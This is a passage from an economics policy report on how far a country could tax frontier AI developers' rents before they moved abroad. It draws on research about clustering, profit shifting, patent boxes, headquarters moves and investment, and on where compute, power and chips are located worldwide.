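The last source is the benefit of working near other AI companies and their suppliers and staff. A company loses that benefit if it leaves alone, but a group of companies could take much of it with them.

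### How much tax a cluster can bear

Baldwin and Krugman (2002), in *Agglomeration, Integration and Tax Harmonization*, explain how a country can tax such a cluster. Their model has two countries, a north and a south, each with the same number of workers, who cannot move, and entrepreneurs, who can. Entrepreneurs who gather in one country enlarge its market, and they lower the cost of living there because consumers no longer pay to ship in goods from abroad. They also compete more directly with one another. Once trade is cheap enough, the benefits of gathering outweigh the added competition, and all industry ends up in the north. Each entrepreneur earns more there than they would alone in the south, and the north can tax part of this difference without losing anyone. Simpson (2015) describes the companies in such a cluster as a tax base that is in effect immobile, up to a point.

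Suppose eleven AI laboratories work in one country. Each earns a rent of 80, plus 2 for every other laboratory in the same country, for a total of 100. Moving costs nothing, and a laboratory that moved abroad alone would earn 80, pay 15 percent tax and keep 68. The home country can therefore tax rents at up to 32 percent without giving any laboratory a reason to move alone. Above that rate, the whole cluster can leave, because each departure lowers the rents of the laboratories that remain.

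At 33 percent, a laboratory keeps 67 by staying and 68 by leaving, so one leaves. The next laboratory would earn 98 at home and 82 abroad, or 65.7 and 69.7 after tax. Each departure makes leaving more profitable for the rest, until all eleven have gone. Each then earns 100 again and keeps 85. A laboratory that returned alone would earn only 80, so none would come back even if the home country abolished the tax. Baldwin and Krugman warn that too high a rate could be catastrophic because the loss might be irreversible.

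The safe rate also depends on what the foreign government might do. If it would cut its rate from 15 to 5 percent to win the laboratories, the home country can charge only 24 percent. Baldwin and Krugman compare a country in this position to a monopolist that keeps its price low enough to discourage competitors from entering. In their model the foreign government never cuts its rate, because it knows the home country will set its own rate low enough to make a cut unprofitable. An agreed minimum tax just below the foreign country's existing rate would remove the threat, and the home country could then raise its rate without making the foreign country worse off.

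Baldwin and Krugman support their theory with data on European corporate tax revenue as a share of the economy from 1965 to 2000. The share was always higher in a group of established industrial countries, including Germany and France, than in Spain, Portugal, Ireland and Greece. The gap widened until the mid-1980s and then narrowed, mostly because revenue rose in the poorer group. This pattern fits their theory better than it fits a simple race to the bottom. But revenue is a crude measure of tax rates, as they acknowledge, because it also depends on how profitable companies are.

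The theory fits AI less well in other respects. In the model, companies benefit from clustering because trade is costly, and the benefit disappears when trade is completely free. AI services cross borders at almost no cost, so an AI cluster would need some other advantage, such as a shared pool of researchers. Baldwin and Krugman expect their results to hold in many models where companies gain from being close together. That seems plausible, and it is all that the example of the eleven laboratories requires. Someone would still have to show how large the gain is for AI.

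The small number of frontier developers is a more serious problem. In the example, the laboratories would all be better off abroad at any home tax rate above 15 percent if they moved together. Between 15 and 32 percent, they stay only because none wants to go first. Thousands of small manufacturers would struggle to coordinate a move, but a handful of laboratories might manage it, especially if a foreign government invited them as a group. A very large laboratory might not need the others to move with it, since it already employs many of the people who make the cluster valuable.

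The model also allows for only one cluster. If three laboratories already worked in the foreign country, the first to arrive from home would earn 86 instead of 80, and the highest safe rate would fall from 32 to about 27 percent. A country can therefore tax its AI cluster more heavily if it has the only one in the world than if it has the largest of several.

### Who earns the rents, and whether they will last

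In June 2026, Wossnig wrote that the frontier laboratories were losing money and that OpenAI's spending was reportedly well above its revenue. Chipmakers and cloud companies may therefore be earning much of the present rent, since they can charge high prices while compute is scarce. A special tax on AI developers would not capture that rent. However, some of these suppliers' earnings may be a normal return on risky investments rather than rent.

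Wossnig describes the developers' rent as "prospective rather than realised" and reports that OpenAI does not expect to be consistently profitable until about 2029 or 2030. The simulation therefore describes a mature industry, and assumes that owners of AI models earn a quarter of the value that cognitive work and AI produce together, or about an eighth of the economy's total output. Wossnig bases this figure on markups in other industries, so it is not a forecast.

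A company's choice of location depends more on expected profit than on current profit. A laboratory with no profit has no rent tax to avoid this year, but the R in the formula includes everything it hopes to earn later. It may even have reason to move early, while it has fewer employees and can sell the rights to its unproven models to a foreign subsidiary at a low price. But many investors will doubt that the distant profits will arrive, and a tax on profits they don't expect will have little effect on their decisions.

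Competition from open-weight models could prevent those profits. Wossnig simulates a country that pays AI rents to foreign owners, and increases the competition those owners face from monopoly to the point where no rent is left. Under monopoly, the foreign owners reinvest their rents and end up with about 69 percent of the country's capital. That share falls toward zero as competition increases. Heavier taxation also reduces foreign ownership, but it raises revenue, while full competition leaves no rent to tax. The same loss of taxable rent should occur in a country that hosts the AI companies.

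We can't use the simulation to estimate how likely this is, because Wossnig sets the amount of competition by hand. In reality, high rents would attract competitors, and low rents might discourage developers from training the next open model. Wossnig reports that Chinese open-weight models led the download charts by early 2026. Downloads show that many people use the free models, but businesses may still pay a large markup for a better one.

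If competition eroded only part of the rents, companies would be less likely to move. Suppose it halved both rents in the first example, to 50 at home and 35 abroad, while moving still cost 5. The highest safe rate would rise from 45.5 to 50.5 percent, but the tax would raise about half as much at any given rate. Competition from open models mainly erodes the rent on know-how, which is the most mobile, because open models need chips and electricity as much as closed ones do. The remaining rents would be easier to tax without driving companies abroad, but more of them would belong to the owners of power, sites and chips than to the developers that a special AI tax would target.

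## How companies have responded to taxes

The highest tax rate that keeps a company at home depends on what it could earn abroad and what the move would cost. Governments can't observe either, but economists can observe what companies did when tax rates changed or differed between places. Hardly any of the companies they studied develop frontier AI, and nearly all of the taxes fell on ordinary profit as well as rents. Still, the evidence shows that companies shift reported profit and patents much more readily than they move headquarters or factories. It is less clear how readily they move research, because the best-known study of this concerns moves between American states rather than countries.

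### Reported profit

*Global profit shifting, 1975–2023*, by Gidron, Wier and Zucman, describes how a multinational can shift profit from its high-tax subsidiaries to its low-tax ones. The high-tax subsidiaries can pay the others royalties, trade with them at artificial prices, or borrow from them and deduct the interest. Royalties would suit an AI developer well. Tax rules require subsidiaries to charge each other what unrelated companies would pay, but if a developer has never sold the full rights to a frontier model, officials have no such price to compare the royalties with.

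Older studies looked for profit shifting by using company accounts to test whether subsidiaries report more profit where taxes are lower. But the accounts are missing in the places that matter most. In *The Missing Profits of Nations*, Tørsløv, Wier and Zucman (2022) could trace only 17 percent of multinationals' global profits to particular subsidiaries using the standard database of company accounts. Apple earned €55.3 billion worldwide in 2016, but the subsidiaries in the database accounted for only €2 billion of it.

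Tørsløv and colleagues instead used national statistics on foreign-owned companies, which include profits booked in tax havens. In Ireland in 2015, foreign-owned companies reported about $8 of profit for every $1 they paid in wages, while local companies reported about 50 cents. They assume that without profit shifting, foreign-owned companies would have the same ratio of profits to wages as local ones. If foreign-owned companies paid $10 billion in Irish wages and reported $80 billion in profit, the local ratio would predict only $5 billion in profit, so they would count the other $75 billion as shifted.

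On this basis, multinationals shifted $616 billion to tax havens in 2015, or 36 percent of the profits they booked outside their home countries. American multinationals shifted more than half of theirs, and others about a quarter. The assumption could be wrong, since foreign companies in Ireland might be more profitable because they use more machinery or do more research. But Tørsløv and colleagues calculate that differences in capital can explain at most a tenth of the gap in profitability. A separate calculation, based on unusually large royalties, fees and interest payments to tax havens, produced a similar total of $649 billion.

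The wage comparison would work less well for AI because it could count real relocation as profit shifting. A developer that actually trained and ran its models in Ireland might earn very large profits with a few hundred employees, and the method would treat most of those profits as shifted.

By 2023 the profits that multinationals shifted had risen to $1,038 billion, according to Gidron and colleagues, but the share of profits shifted had slipped to 34 percent. American companies account for the whole decline in the share since 2018. Theirs fell from over 50 percent to 41 percent, while that of other multinationals rose from 27 to 31 percent. The United States had cut its corporate tax rate from 35 to 21 percent at the start of 2018 and adopted new rules against profit shifting. Britain raised its rate by 5 points between 2015 and 2023 and lost a growing share of its corporate tax revenue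 over those years. Gidron and colleagues warn that these are correlations over a short period, and the effect of the lower American rate can't be separated from that of the new rules.

A special tax on AI profits would again widen the gap between American and foreign tax rates, and the industry's main assets are easy to transfer on paper. Gidron and colleagues suggest that the growth of giant American technology companies may explain why the share of foreign profits going to tax havens rose from about 22 percent in 2010 to 36 percent in 2015, although they haven't tested this. A tax poorly protected against profit shifting would therefore most likely raise much less money than expected, while the laboratories would stay where they are.

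Stopping companies from shifting profits abroad can reduce investment at home. *Anti Tax Avoidance Rules and the Real Effects on Foreign Direct Investment* reports that foreign investment fell in countries that tightened their rules and rose in lower-income countries, which suggests that companies redirected some of their investment. This fits the earlier calculation, in which a company that could report half its rent abroad tolerated a much higher tax at home. The pattern may not hold for frontier AI research, though, because lower-income countries are not an obvious place to do it.

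### Patents

Many countries have a patent box, a scheme that taxes income from patents, and sometimes from other intellectual property, at a reduced rate. *Patent Boxes Design, Patents Location and Local R&D* (Alstadsæter, Barrios and colleagues, 2018) examined where the 2,000 companies with the largest research budgets registered patents between 2000 and 2012. It covered the pharmaceutical, car, and information and communications technology industries in 33 countries. Twelve of the countries had a patent box, and ten of those introduced it during the period, so the researchers could compare registrations before and after. The average box cut the tax rate by about 18 percentage points.

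Each extra point of tax advantage increased the number of patents in a country by 11.8 percent in pharmaceuticals, 17 percent in cars and 8.6 percent in ICT, though the ICT estimate was only weakly significant. The effect was largest for the patents that were probably the most valuable. Alstadsæter and colleagues suggest that ICT companies respond less because their products become obsolete sooner, which leaves less time for elaborate tax planning to pay off. The same could be true of AI models.

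Companies generally didn't move their research along with their patents. The researchers counted the inventors living in each country and found that their number grew more slowly when the tax advantage was larger. But it grew faster in countries that granted the lower rate only for inventions developed locally. Alstadsæter and colleagues mention GlaxoSmithKline, a British drug company that moved the rights to its vaccines to Belgium, mainly for tax reasons, but kept its physical investment at home.

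The number of patents that cross borders for tax reasons is less certain than these large percentages suggest, for two reasons. First, governments may introduce patent boxes because they already expect more research, which would make the boxes look more effective than they are. Alstadsæter and colleagues found little sign that existing business research predicted which governments adopted a box, but they concede that they can't rule this out. Second, in an earlier study they cite, Bradley and colleagues also found that lower rates led to more patent applications, but they attributed the increase to domestic owners and inventors and found no extra foreign patents.

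Unlike a patent, a trained model can remain secret and unregistered, which makes it harder for researchers to track but not harder to transfer. The patent boxes that attracted the most patents also covered other rights, such as copyrights and trademarks, and a country that wanted to attract the income from AI models could extend its box to those models.

### Legal headquarters

A company's legal home matters when its government taxes profits earned abroad. Suppose a subsidiary pays 12.5 percent tax in Ireland, and its parent's country charges 35 percent on worldwide profits, with a credit for foreign tax. The parent owes another 22.5 percent when it brings the money home. It would owe nothing more in a country that exempts foreign profits, so it can escape the extra tax by moving its headquarters to one.

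*Relocation of headquarters and international taxation* (Voget, 2011) compared 140 multinationals that moved their headquarters to another country between 1997 and 2007 with 1,943 that did not. About 6 percent of all multinationals moved in that period. Voget estimates that raising the tax on repatriated profits by 10 percentage points would increase that share by 2.2 points, to about 8 percent.

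Low foreign taxes should encourage a company to leave only if its home country charges the extra tax, which provides a check on the study's design. In a longer working-paper version, Voget's *Headquarter Relocations and International Taxation* (2009), low foreign taxes had, as expected, no detectable effect on whether companies left home countries that exempted foreign profits.

The working paper also found no effect from the home country's ordinary tax rate. This is only mildly reassuring, because the calculation controlled for every permanent difference between countries. It could detect only the effect of rate changes within a country, and these may have been too small or too few. The paper did find more departures after governments began taxing certain profits of foreign subsidiaries immediately, as a defense against profit shifting. When Britain proposed stricter rules of this kind,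 the drug company Shire announced in 2008 that it would move from Basingstoke to Dublin. About a dozen other companies followed that year, and the government shelved the most controversial parts of its plan.

Most of the moves in Voget's data were takeovers, in which a foreign company bought the multinational and became its new parent. Such a deal can happen without any researchers moving. Companies also have other reasons for these deals, and tax may be the deciding factor in only a few cases. Laamanen, Simula and Torstila (*Cross-border relocations of headquarters in Europe*, 2012) studied 52 moves of corporate and regional headquarters and found that they were becoming more common, but the sample is too small to support many conclusions about any one industry.

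Two of Voget's findings suggest that AI developers would be less likely than the average company to move their headquarters. High-technology companies were less likely to move, perhaps because they need specialized staff nearby. So were multinationals whose foreign subsidiaries were losing money, and Voget suggests that these companies may still be at a stage when the location of their headquarters is a secondary concern. That description fits an AI developer that is spending heavily and is far from making a profit fairly well, although its incentive to move would grow once it became profitable.

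### Plants and other investment

Most research on real investment measures how much foreign companies' investment in a country changes when its tax rate does. Economists usually express this as a semi-elasticity, the percentage change in investment for each percentage-point change in the tax rate. *What a difference does it make?* (De Mooij and Ederveen, 2006) collected 427 such estimates. On average, investment fell by 3.7 percent for each point of tax increase, but a few very large estimates raised that average, and the median was 2.9 percent. After adjusting for differences in method, De Mooij and Ederveen settled on a typical fall of 2.1 percent.

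*FDI and Taxation* (Feld and Heckemeyer, 2011) later collected 704 estimates and found a median of 2.5 percent. It also found that studies of whole countries report larger effects than studies of individual companies, and it found publication bias, which arises when researchers or journals favor some results over others. *Do corporate tax cuts boost economic growth?* (Gechert and Heimberger, 2021) found the same problem in research on growth, where studies reporting that tax cuts increase growth were overrepresented. After correcting for this, it could not rule out that corporate taxes have no effect on growth. Growth is a different question from where companies invest, but this bias is a reason to be wary of averaging published estimates.

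The word "investment" is also misleading here, because a foreign company that buys an existing factory adds to total foreign direct investment without building anything. De Mooij and Ederveen quote an estimate that mergers and acquisitions made up about 80 percent of foreign direct investment in rich countries in 2000. In their analysis, studies of mergers and acquisitions reported much smaller tax effects than studies of foreign investment as a whole. Studies of new and expanded plants initially showed larger effects, but the difference was no longer significant after de Mooij and Ederveen changed how they compared American states.

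Tax rates are almost as hard to measure as investment. A statutory rate doesn't account for deductions, and the tax companies pay depends partly on how profitable they are. *The Tax-Elasticity of Tangible Fixed Assets*, which covers 19 industries between 2001 and 2020, shows that estimates of effective tax rates contain large errors when they leave out how each industry finances itself and what kinds of assets it owns. An AI company with a lot of short-lived equipment could face a very different effective rate from a car manufacturer under the same law.

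De Mooij and Ederveen separated studies that measured the tax on a project that only just earns its normal return from studies that measured the average tax on a more profitable project. In the second group, each percentage point of tax reduced investment by about 2.4 percentage points more than in the first. Theory predicts this difference if companies choose locations by comparing their total profit after tax. It suggests that much of the effect on investment would remain even if the normal return were exempt from tax.

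These estimates are not leakage rates, because they measure only the investment that a country loses. Some of that investment may move to another country, and companies may cancel the rest. Giroud and Rauh (2019), in *State Taxation and the Reallocation of Business Activity*, distinguished relocation from cancellation within the United States, using Census data on companies with establishments in several states. When a state raised its corporate tax, these companies closed establishments and cut jobs there. About half of the effect was activity that they moved to other states, and the rest was a real reduction.

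That implies a leakage rate of about 50 percent within companies. The figure leaves out any expansion by unrelated competitors. It also describes moves between states, which involve no change of currency, immigration rules or national law. The response was strongest in industries that sell to distant customers and depend little on a particular site. AI services can be sold to distant customers, but data centers are somewhat tied to particular sites because they need power.

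### What a 10-point tax rise would do

Suppose a country attracts $100 billion of foreign investment and raises its tax on all corporate profit by 10 percentage points. If each point reduces investment by 2.5 percent, close to the median that Feld and Heckemeyer report, the reductions compound to about 22 percent, leaving about $78 billion. The fall would be 19 percent under de Mooij and Ederveen's typical estimate and almost a third under their unadjusted average.

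A 10 percent tax on rents takes less than 10 percent of a company's profit, and how much less depends on how much of that profit is rent. The data center described earlier earned $1.8 billion a year, of which $0.3 billion was rent. A company that earned $10 billion on the same capital would have $8.5 billion of rent.

| | Data center | High-rent company |
|---|---|---|
| Annual profit | $1.8 billion | $10 billion |
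| Normal return | $1.5 billion | $1.5 billion |
| Rent | $0.3 billion | $8.5 billion |
| 10% tax on the rent | $0.03 billion | $0.85 billion |
| Tax as a share of profit | 1.7% | 8.5% |
| Implied fall in investment | 4% | 19% |

The last row is based on the assumption that investment falls by 2.5 percent for each percentage point of total profit the tax takes. This probably overstates the response to a rent tax, since ordinary profit taxes also discourage projects that only just earn a normal return, which a rent tax does not. But the comparison between the columns should hold. For a company whose profit is mostly rent, a rent tax is nearly as strong a reason to invest elsewhere as an ordinary profit tax at the same rate. The exemption for the normal return helps the data center much more.

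If half of the lost investment reappeared abroad, as it did in other states in Giroud and Rauh's data, a 19 percent fall in investment at home would move 9.5 percent of the original investment to other countries. The same arithmetic would be unreliable for a 50 percent tax, which would take 42.5 percent of the high-rent company's profit, because the studies mostly compare ordinary corporate tax rates.

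The estimates also apply better to smaller countries that host an American developer's research office or data center than to the United States, because they describe foreign companies choosing where to invest. The United States would mostly be taxing its own companies, whose founders, staff and main customers are already there. These companies have more to lose by leaving than a company choosing between two foreign sites, so their response to a tax could well be weaker.

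### Research

If governments mainly fear losing frontier research, studies of research spending should be the most relevant, but there are fewer of them. *Beggar Thy Neighbor?* (Wilson, 2009) examined the tax credits that American states offer for research and development. A credit increased research in the state that offered it, but decreases in other states offset nearly all of the increase, so the credits had almost no effect on the national total.

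This result is the strongest support for leakage in the economic literature. If research moves to whichever state makes it cheapest, a state that made research more expensive would presumably lose it to its neighbors, with a leakage rate close to 100 percent. A company can assign its next project to an existing laboratory in another state without asking anyone to emigrate.

Knoll, Riedel and colleagues (2021), in *Cross-Border Effects of R&D Tax Incentives*, found that when a country made its tax treatment of research more generous, multinationals in Europe did more research there and less in their subsidiaries elsewhere. Companies that already have laboratories in more than one country can evidently shift research across borders. A company without a foreign laboratory would have to build one first.

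Both studies concern measures that change the cost of an extra dollar's worth of research. A 10 percent credit makes every project cheaper, including one that barely seems worth doing. A cash-flow tax doesn't change whether such a project is worth doing, so it would drive research abroad only if the developer expected a larger after-tax rent from doing the work there.

Even that depends on where the tax authorities think the rent arises. Suppose a developer moves a research team to Canada but keeps the rights to its models and its customers in the United States. An American tax on the profits from those models would take the same share as before. The developer might even lose money by moving the team if it could no longer deduct the research costs from its American profits. In the patent data, companies moved the taxable rights without the researchers, and a developer facing a rent tax would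 have good reason to do the same.

### When home and foreign investment rise and fall together

Several studies have found that a company's foreign and domestic operations can support each other, whereas the leakage argument usually assumes that foreign operations replace domestic ones. *Cross-border tax effects on affiliate investment* (Becker and Riedel, 2012) found that, among European multinationals, a higher tax in the parent's country reduced investment by its foreign subsidiaries. One explanation is that the parent provides inputs, such as technology and management, that it shares with its subsidiaries. If the tax leads the parent to provide less of these, the subsidiaries become less productive too.

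The 2017 American tax reform provides similar evidence. Using company tax records, Chodorow-Reich, Smith and colleagues (2024) found in *Tax Policy and Investment in a Global Economy* that firms with larger tax cuts invested more at home than firms with smaller ones. The reform also gave multinationals new incentives to invest abroad, which increased both their foreign and domestic investment. This would be hard to explain if foreign investment always replaced domestic investment.

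American companies could once earn profits in Puerto Rico almost free of federal tax, and many shifted profits there from the mainland. Suárez Serrato (2018), in *Unintended Consequences of Eliminating Tax Havens*, found that after Congress phased out this tax break, companies that had relied on it cut their investment in the United States. They moved some of that investment abroad, but their worldwide investment also fell, so only part of the American loss was leakage to other countries.

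The Puerto Rican case also supports the earlier point that profit shifting can keep real investment at home. When the tax break ended, mainland operations became more expensive, even though their official tax rate hadn't changed.

These studies weaken the case for a leakage rate near 100 percent, but they can't show how AI companies would respond. Foreign data centers that run American-made models would probably shrink along with research at home. A training center abroad, however, could do the same work as the one at home and grow at its expense. Many developers will want both kinds of site, so a single company could have negative leakage in one part of its business and nearly complete leakage in another.

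### From thousands of companies to a handful

An average response is most useful when a tax falls on many companies. If a tax reduces investment by an average of 19 percent across a thousand manufacturers, some will leave, others will trim their plans, and the total will be fairly predictable. With five frontier developers, one board's decision could determine whether the country loses almost nothing or a fifth of the industry.

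Voget estimates that companies have an average 6 percent chance of moving their headquarters within a decade. If each of five AI developers had that chance, the chance that at least one would leave is 27 percent. Adding 10 percentage points to the tax on repatriated profits raises each company's chance to 8.2 percent and the chance of at least one departure to 35 percent. This calculation assumes that the five decide independently, which may be wrong if they benefit from working near each other. The estimated rate also comes mainly from takeovers, but few foreign companies could afford to buy a leading AI developer, and a government that cared about the technology would have strong reasons to block the sale.

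Large companies may differ from the average in other ways. In one version of Voget's analysis, larger multinationals were more likely to move, but only when size was measured by sales instead of assets. When Alstadsæter and colleagues removed the 5 percent of companies with the most patents from their data, the response to patent boxes stayed about the same. Those companies were therefore not driving the result, although this doesn't show how they behave by themselves.

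A few large companies can also get a tax changed without moving, by threatening to leave. The British government retreated after about a dozen departures, and a developer with a large share of a country's AI research could make a more serious threat. If the legislature gave in before the developer moved, company statistics would show no leakage. Past behavior is therefore an incomplete guide, because researchers can study only the tax increases that survived lobbying.

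The studies are even less useful on security. None separately estimates how companies respond when a government might block their technology from leaving the country, or when their largest contracts might depend on staying. Voget does credit stricter exit taxes and the American government's preference for buying from domestic firms with stopping an earlier wave of departures. An AI developer that moved could lose defense work and face restrictions on what it could take with it, and those costs would grow with the importance of its models. The earlier formula treated the cost of moving as a small fixed sum that large rents would soon outweigh, which may be badly wrong for such companies.

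## What ties frontier AI to its location and where it could go

An AI developer that wants to leave a country has to find compute, electricity, capital, staff and customers somewhere else. The difficulty of doing so determines the rent it could earn abroad and the cost of moving, which both appear in the earlier formula. Money can cross a border in a day and chips in a week or two, but a large new supply of electricity can take years to secure.

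### Most of the world's AI compute is new

The United States has acquired 72 percent of the AI compute sold worldwide since 2022, and 78 percent of what was sold in the first half of 2026, according to estimates by the research organization Epoch AI reported in *美國獨佔全球AI算力逾七成 加速拉大與中國差距* (何, 2026). Epoch AI relied mainly on customs records, because nearly all advanced AI chips pass through packaging plants in Taiwan. China has about 18 percent of the chips but only 10 percent of the compute, because many of its chips are weaker.

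The American share of AI compute, now 72 percent, could fall quickly because chip sales are growing so fast. Josh You finds in *New global AI computing capacity is doubling every 9 months* that the compute sold each quarter has grown by a factor of about 2.5 a year since 2024. At that pace, about 60 percent of all the compute ever sold is less than a year old, and next year's sales will be one and a half times everything sold so far. If every existing chip stayed where it was but all of next year's went to other countries, the American share would fall to 29 percent.

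The American share of new compute is rising. But if new chips went abroad instead, the ones already in American data centers would keep the industry in place for only a year or two. A tax would affect where compute is located mainly through new orders, which is also where the evidence for carbon leakage was strongest.

### Electricity is the slowest part to move

New chips need a building with enough power. *The Compute Coalition* (Phillips-Robins, Tawil and Winter-Levy, 2026), a report for the Carnegie Endowment, a foreign-policy think tank, models what data centers earn in different countries and concludes that the speed of getting power matters most. For an illustrative 100-megawatt site in the United States, opening a year late costs more than $500 million over the site's life, or more than 5 percent of its total value. Doubling the price of electricity would cost less, and losing the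 usual state tax breaks would cost roughly $300 million. Chips and other computer equipment make up most of a data center's cost and are priced similarly everywhere, so cheap land or labor makes little difference.

Ordinary differences in tax are therefore too small to justify a long wait for power abroad. A special tax on rents could be larger. A 50 percent rent tax would take $150 million a year from the earlier $10 billion data center, which earned $300 million of rent a year. The tax would need more than three years to cost as much as a $500 million delay, and many of the chips might be obsolete by then. But the high-rent company in the previous section would pay $850 million in one year at a rate of 10 percent. If it could avoid the tax by building abroad, waiting a year for power would be worthwhile.

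Other countries have little spare data center capacity for American AI developers to move into. *The Chinese AI Infrastructure Boom* (Everlyn, Patel and Schaabi, 2026) puts American capacity at 56 gigawatts at the end of 2026 and Chinese capacity at more than 24. The rest of Asia and the Pacific has about 15, Europe, the Middle East and Africa together about 14, and Latin America about 2. The roughly 31 gigawatts in those regions serve every kind of computing, and other customers already use much of that capacity. American developers could build their next data centers abroad, but they have nowhere there to move the computing they already run in the United States.

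The American advantage in speed is also fragile. The United States and the United Arab Emirates top Phillips-Robins and colleagues' ranking, but a one-year delay would drop the United States to fifth, behind the Emirates, Finland, Canada and India. Such a delay is plausible. A Gallup poll cited on AIAIAI.FYI's *AI data center map* found that 71 percent of American adults oppose AI data centers in their area. The same page cites a government-backed projection that data centers will use between 6.7 and 12 percent of the country's electricity by 2028, up from 4.4 percent in 2023. Local opposition could push as many data centers abroad as a moderate tax would, and ITIF's examples of developers scouting Brazil and Mexico involved this kind of opposition.

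### Capital, staff and customers

Capital is the easiest to move. According to Phillips-Robins and colleagues, the largest American technology companies will spend about $670 billion on compute in 2026, out of almost $1 trillion worldwide. They can spend that money on a site in Finland as readily as on one in Texas. Investment already crosses borders. Deloitte's *Tech sovereignty* describes a planned €8.5 billion data center whose partners are the French developer Mistral, Nvidia and the Abu Dhabi investment company MGX.

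Staff are much harder to move. A laboratory that relocated would need visas for its researchers, and some of them would rather take a job with a competitor across town. A profits tax doesn't lower their salaries, so they would have little reason of their own to leave, although those with shares would care about the company's value. *Countering China's Challenge to American AI Leadership*, Chhabra's (2025) testimony to the US Senate on behalf of Anthropic, notes that the United States benefits enormously from foreign researchers, many of them Chinese. People who have emigrated once may be willing to do so again, but American immigration rules probably affect that decision more than a corporate tax would.

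Most customers don't prevent a developer from moving abroad, and the World Bank describes compute as highly tradable across borders. But defense ministries will want their supplier in their own country, and a few uses, such as live speech, need a nearby data center for quick replies.

### Training can leave without the laboratory

During a training run, thousands of chips continually exchange results, so they need fast connections to one another. They can be far from the model's developers and users. The largest cluster Amazon has built for Anthropic is in New Carlisle, Indiana, well over a thousand miles from Anthropic's headquarters in San Francisco. Putting it in Alberta, Canada, instead would have changed the research little.

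A developer could therefore train its next model abroad and keep its research organization at home. The home country would lose construction work, local tax revenue and some control over the hardware, but it would keep the researchers, the knowledge of how to build the next model and, in most cases, the legal rights that earn the rent.

Whether a tax encourages developers to move computing abroad depends on what it taxes. Wyden's plan would tax the receipts of data centers in the United States, so a developer could avoid it by renting compute elsewhere. A tax on the developer's worldwide excess profits would be the same wherever the training took place. To escape that tax, the developer would have to move its legal home, the rights to its models or its research, but it could keep its chips in the United States.

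Large data centers can't leave quickly, but a laboratory with a few thousand employees could move to Toronto and continue to rent American compute. The figures on chips and power therefore offer only limited reassurance that a rent tax wouldn't push AI development abroad. A laboratory is tied to its location mostly by its staff, investors and government contracts, along with whatever legal power the government has to stop it from moving.

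### What other countries offer

The main alternatives differ in tax, power and chips, and none is clearly better than the United States on all three.

| Destination | Tax on profits | Power | Advanced American chips |
|---|---|---|---|
| Britain, Canada and Japan | About 25 to 30 percent | Canada is fast; much of Europe is slow | Mostly available |
| Gulf states | In the Emirates, 9 percent, or 15 percent for large multinationals | The Emirates are among the fastest | Washington must license them |
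| India | Exemption proposed for foreign cloud companies' overseas sales until 2047 | Slower than the leaders, but in the top five | Mostly available |
| China | 25 percent, or 15 percent for approved technology companies | Abundant | Largely barred |

Allied countries are the easiest places for an American laboratory to work, but they don't have low taxes. Leaving state taxes and deductions aside, a special tax would have to add more than 4 percentage points to the US federal rate of 21 percent before Britain's ordinary rate of 25 percent was lower. Most allies also have little compute. Phillips-Robins and colleagues found that the major AI data centers publicly reported in Europe appear to have less computing power combined than the New Carlisle cluster. Germany came last in their ranking because its projects take longest. Canada and Finland did much better, mainly because developers can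 get power there sooner.

The Emirates offer low taxes, plentiful energy and large public investment funds. Low tax is evidently not enough, since their rate is below the American one and no leading American laboratory has moved its research there. War is also a risk. In Phillips-Robins and colleagues' model, fighting in the Middle East that delayed projects by 18 months would drop the Emirates to fourth place.

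The Emirates also need American permission for chips. On November 19, 2026, the United States adopted a rule that restores earlier license requirements for several groups of countries, including the Emirates and Saudi Arabia. According to Morrison Foerster's *BIS Issues Interim Final Rule Targeting GPU Remote Access* (2026), the rule also adds Indonesia, Malaysia, Singapore, Brazil and Thailand. The US government could approve fewer chips for these countries if it worried that its tax would push compute there.

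For the five added countries, the rule exempts buyers with headquarters in the United States. An American developer can ship chips to its data center in Malaysia without a license, but it would lose the exemption if it moved its headquarters to Canada. Moving its headquarters abroad for tax reasons would therefore make it harder to get chips in some places where it might want to build.

Huawei, China's leading AI chip designer, can't fill the gap for now. Shilov (2026) reports that the company has put off selling its AI chips abroad because Chinese customers want more than it can make (*Huawei shelves global AI chip rollout as China's own demand outstrips supply*).

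### India's tax holiday

India has made the most explicit tax offer. Under its 2026–27 budget, a foreign company that uses data centers in India to provide cloud services to customers elsewhere would owe no Indian tax on that income until March 31, 2047. The company would have to buy its data center services from a government-approved Indian operator, and sales to Indian users wouldn't qualify, according to Bloomberg Government's *India Budget Paved Way for Tax Investment with Tax Certainty*. Vikaspedia's *Budget 2026–27 sets the stage for India as a global hub* explains that the company would have to serve Indian customers through an Indian reseller so that those sales remain taxable.

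The Indian operator still pays tax on its own profit. If it belongs to the same group as the foreign company, the budget lets it calculate that profit as 15 percent of its costs. An operator that spends $1 billion a year would report $150 million of profit in India, and the rest of the group's profit from overseas customers would be exempt there. *Budget 2026* (Agarwal, 2026) quotes experts who expect the holiday to bring in $70 billion to $100 billion of investment. Even the higher figure is about 15 percent of what the largest American technology companies will spend in 2026 alone.

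In the earlier formula, cutting the foreign tax rate from 15 percent to zero lowered the highest safe home rate from 45.5 to 35 percent. That calculation assumed that a company escapes the home tax when it leaves. India's holiday waives only Indian tax, so an American company that moved its servers to Mumbai would still owe an American tax on its worldwide rents. The holiday would be much more useful for avoiding a tax on American data centers. It covers the sale of cloud services, so it is less clear how much it would help a developer that only wanted to train a model in India.

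### An American laboratory in China

An American laboratory is very unlikely to move to China, though American warnings about leakage often mention China as a destination. China's attraction is electricity. Chhabra told the Senate that China added more than 400 gigawatts of generating capacity in 2024, over ten times as much as the United States. China keeps 80 to 100 percent more capacity than it needs, while American grids typically keep a reserve of about 15 percent.

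Chip controls are an obstacle to moving a frontier laboratory to China. The November rule requires a license to supply advanced chips to a data center anywhere in the world if it will provide significant computing power to a company headquartered in China. Garcia Herrero (2026) says in *ASEAN data center boom hit by US chip controls* that the threshold is low enough to cover almost any AI data center. A laboratory that moved its headquarters from San Francisco to Shanghai to escape a tax on its rents could therefore lose access to the advanced chips it needs to earn them, in Malaysia and Norway as well as in China.

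The alternative sites in China are small. In *What Huawei's Horinger data center reveals about China's compute gap*, Cottier and Bye (2026) studied a Huawei campus in Inner Mongolia for Epoch AI. They concluded in November that the chips operating there match about 81,000 Nvidia H100s, roughly 7 percent of the capacity of the largest American site, SpaceX's Colossus 2 in Tennessee. They counted cooling units on satellite images to estimate how much power the buildings could use, then used Huawei's chip sales to work out what the buildings probably contained.

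Cottier and Bye's estimate is uncertain, ranging from 36,000 to 141,000 H100s, or about 3 to 12 percent of Colossus 2. But they searched for other large Chinese sites and found only two likely to match or slightly exceed Horinger, and they expect Horinger to remain far behind Colossus until at least 2028.

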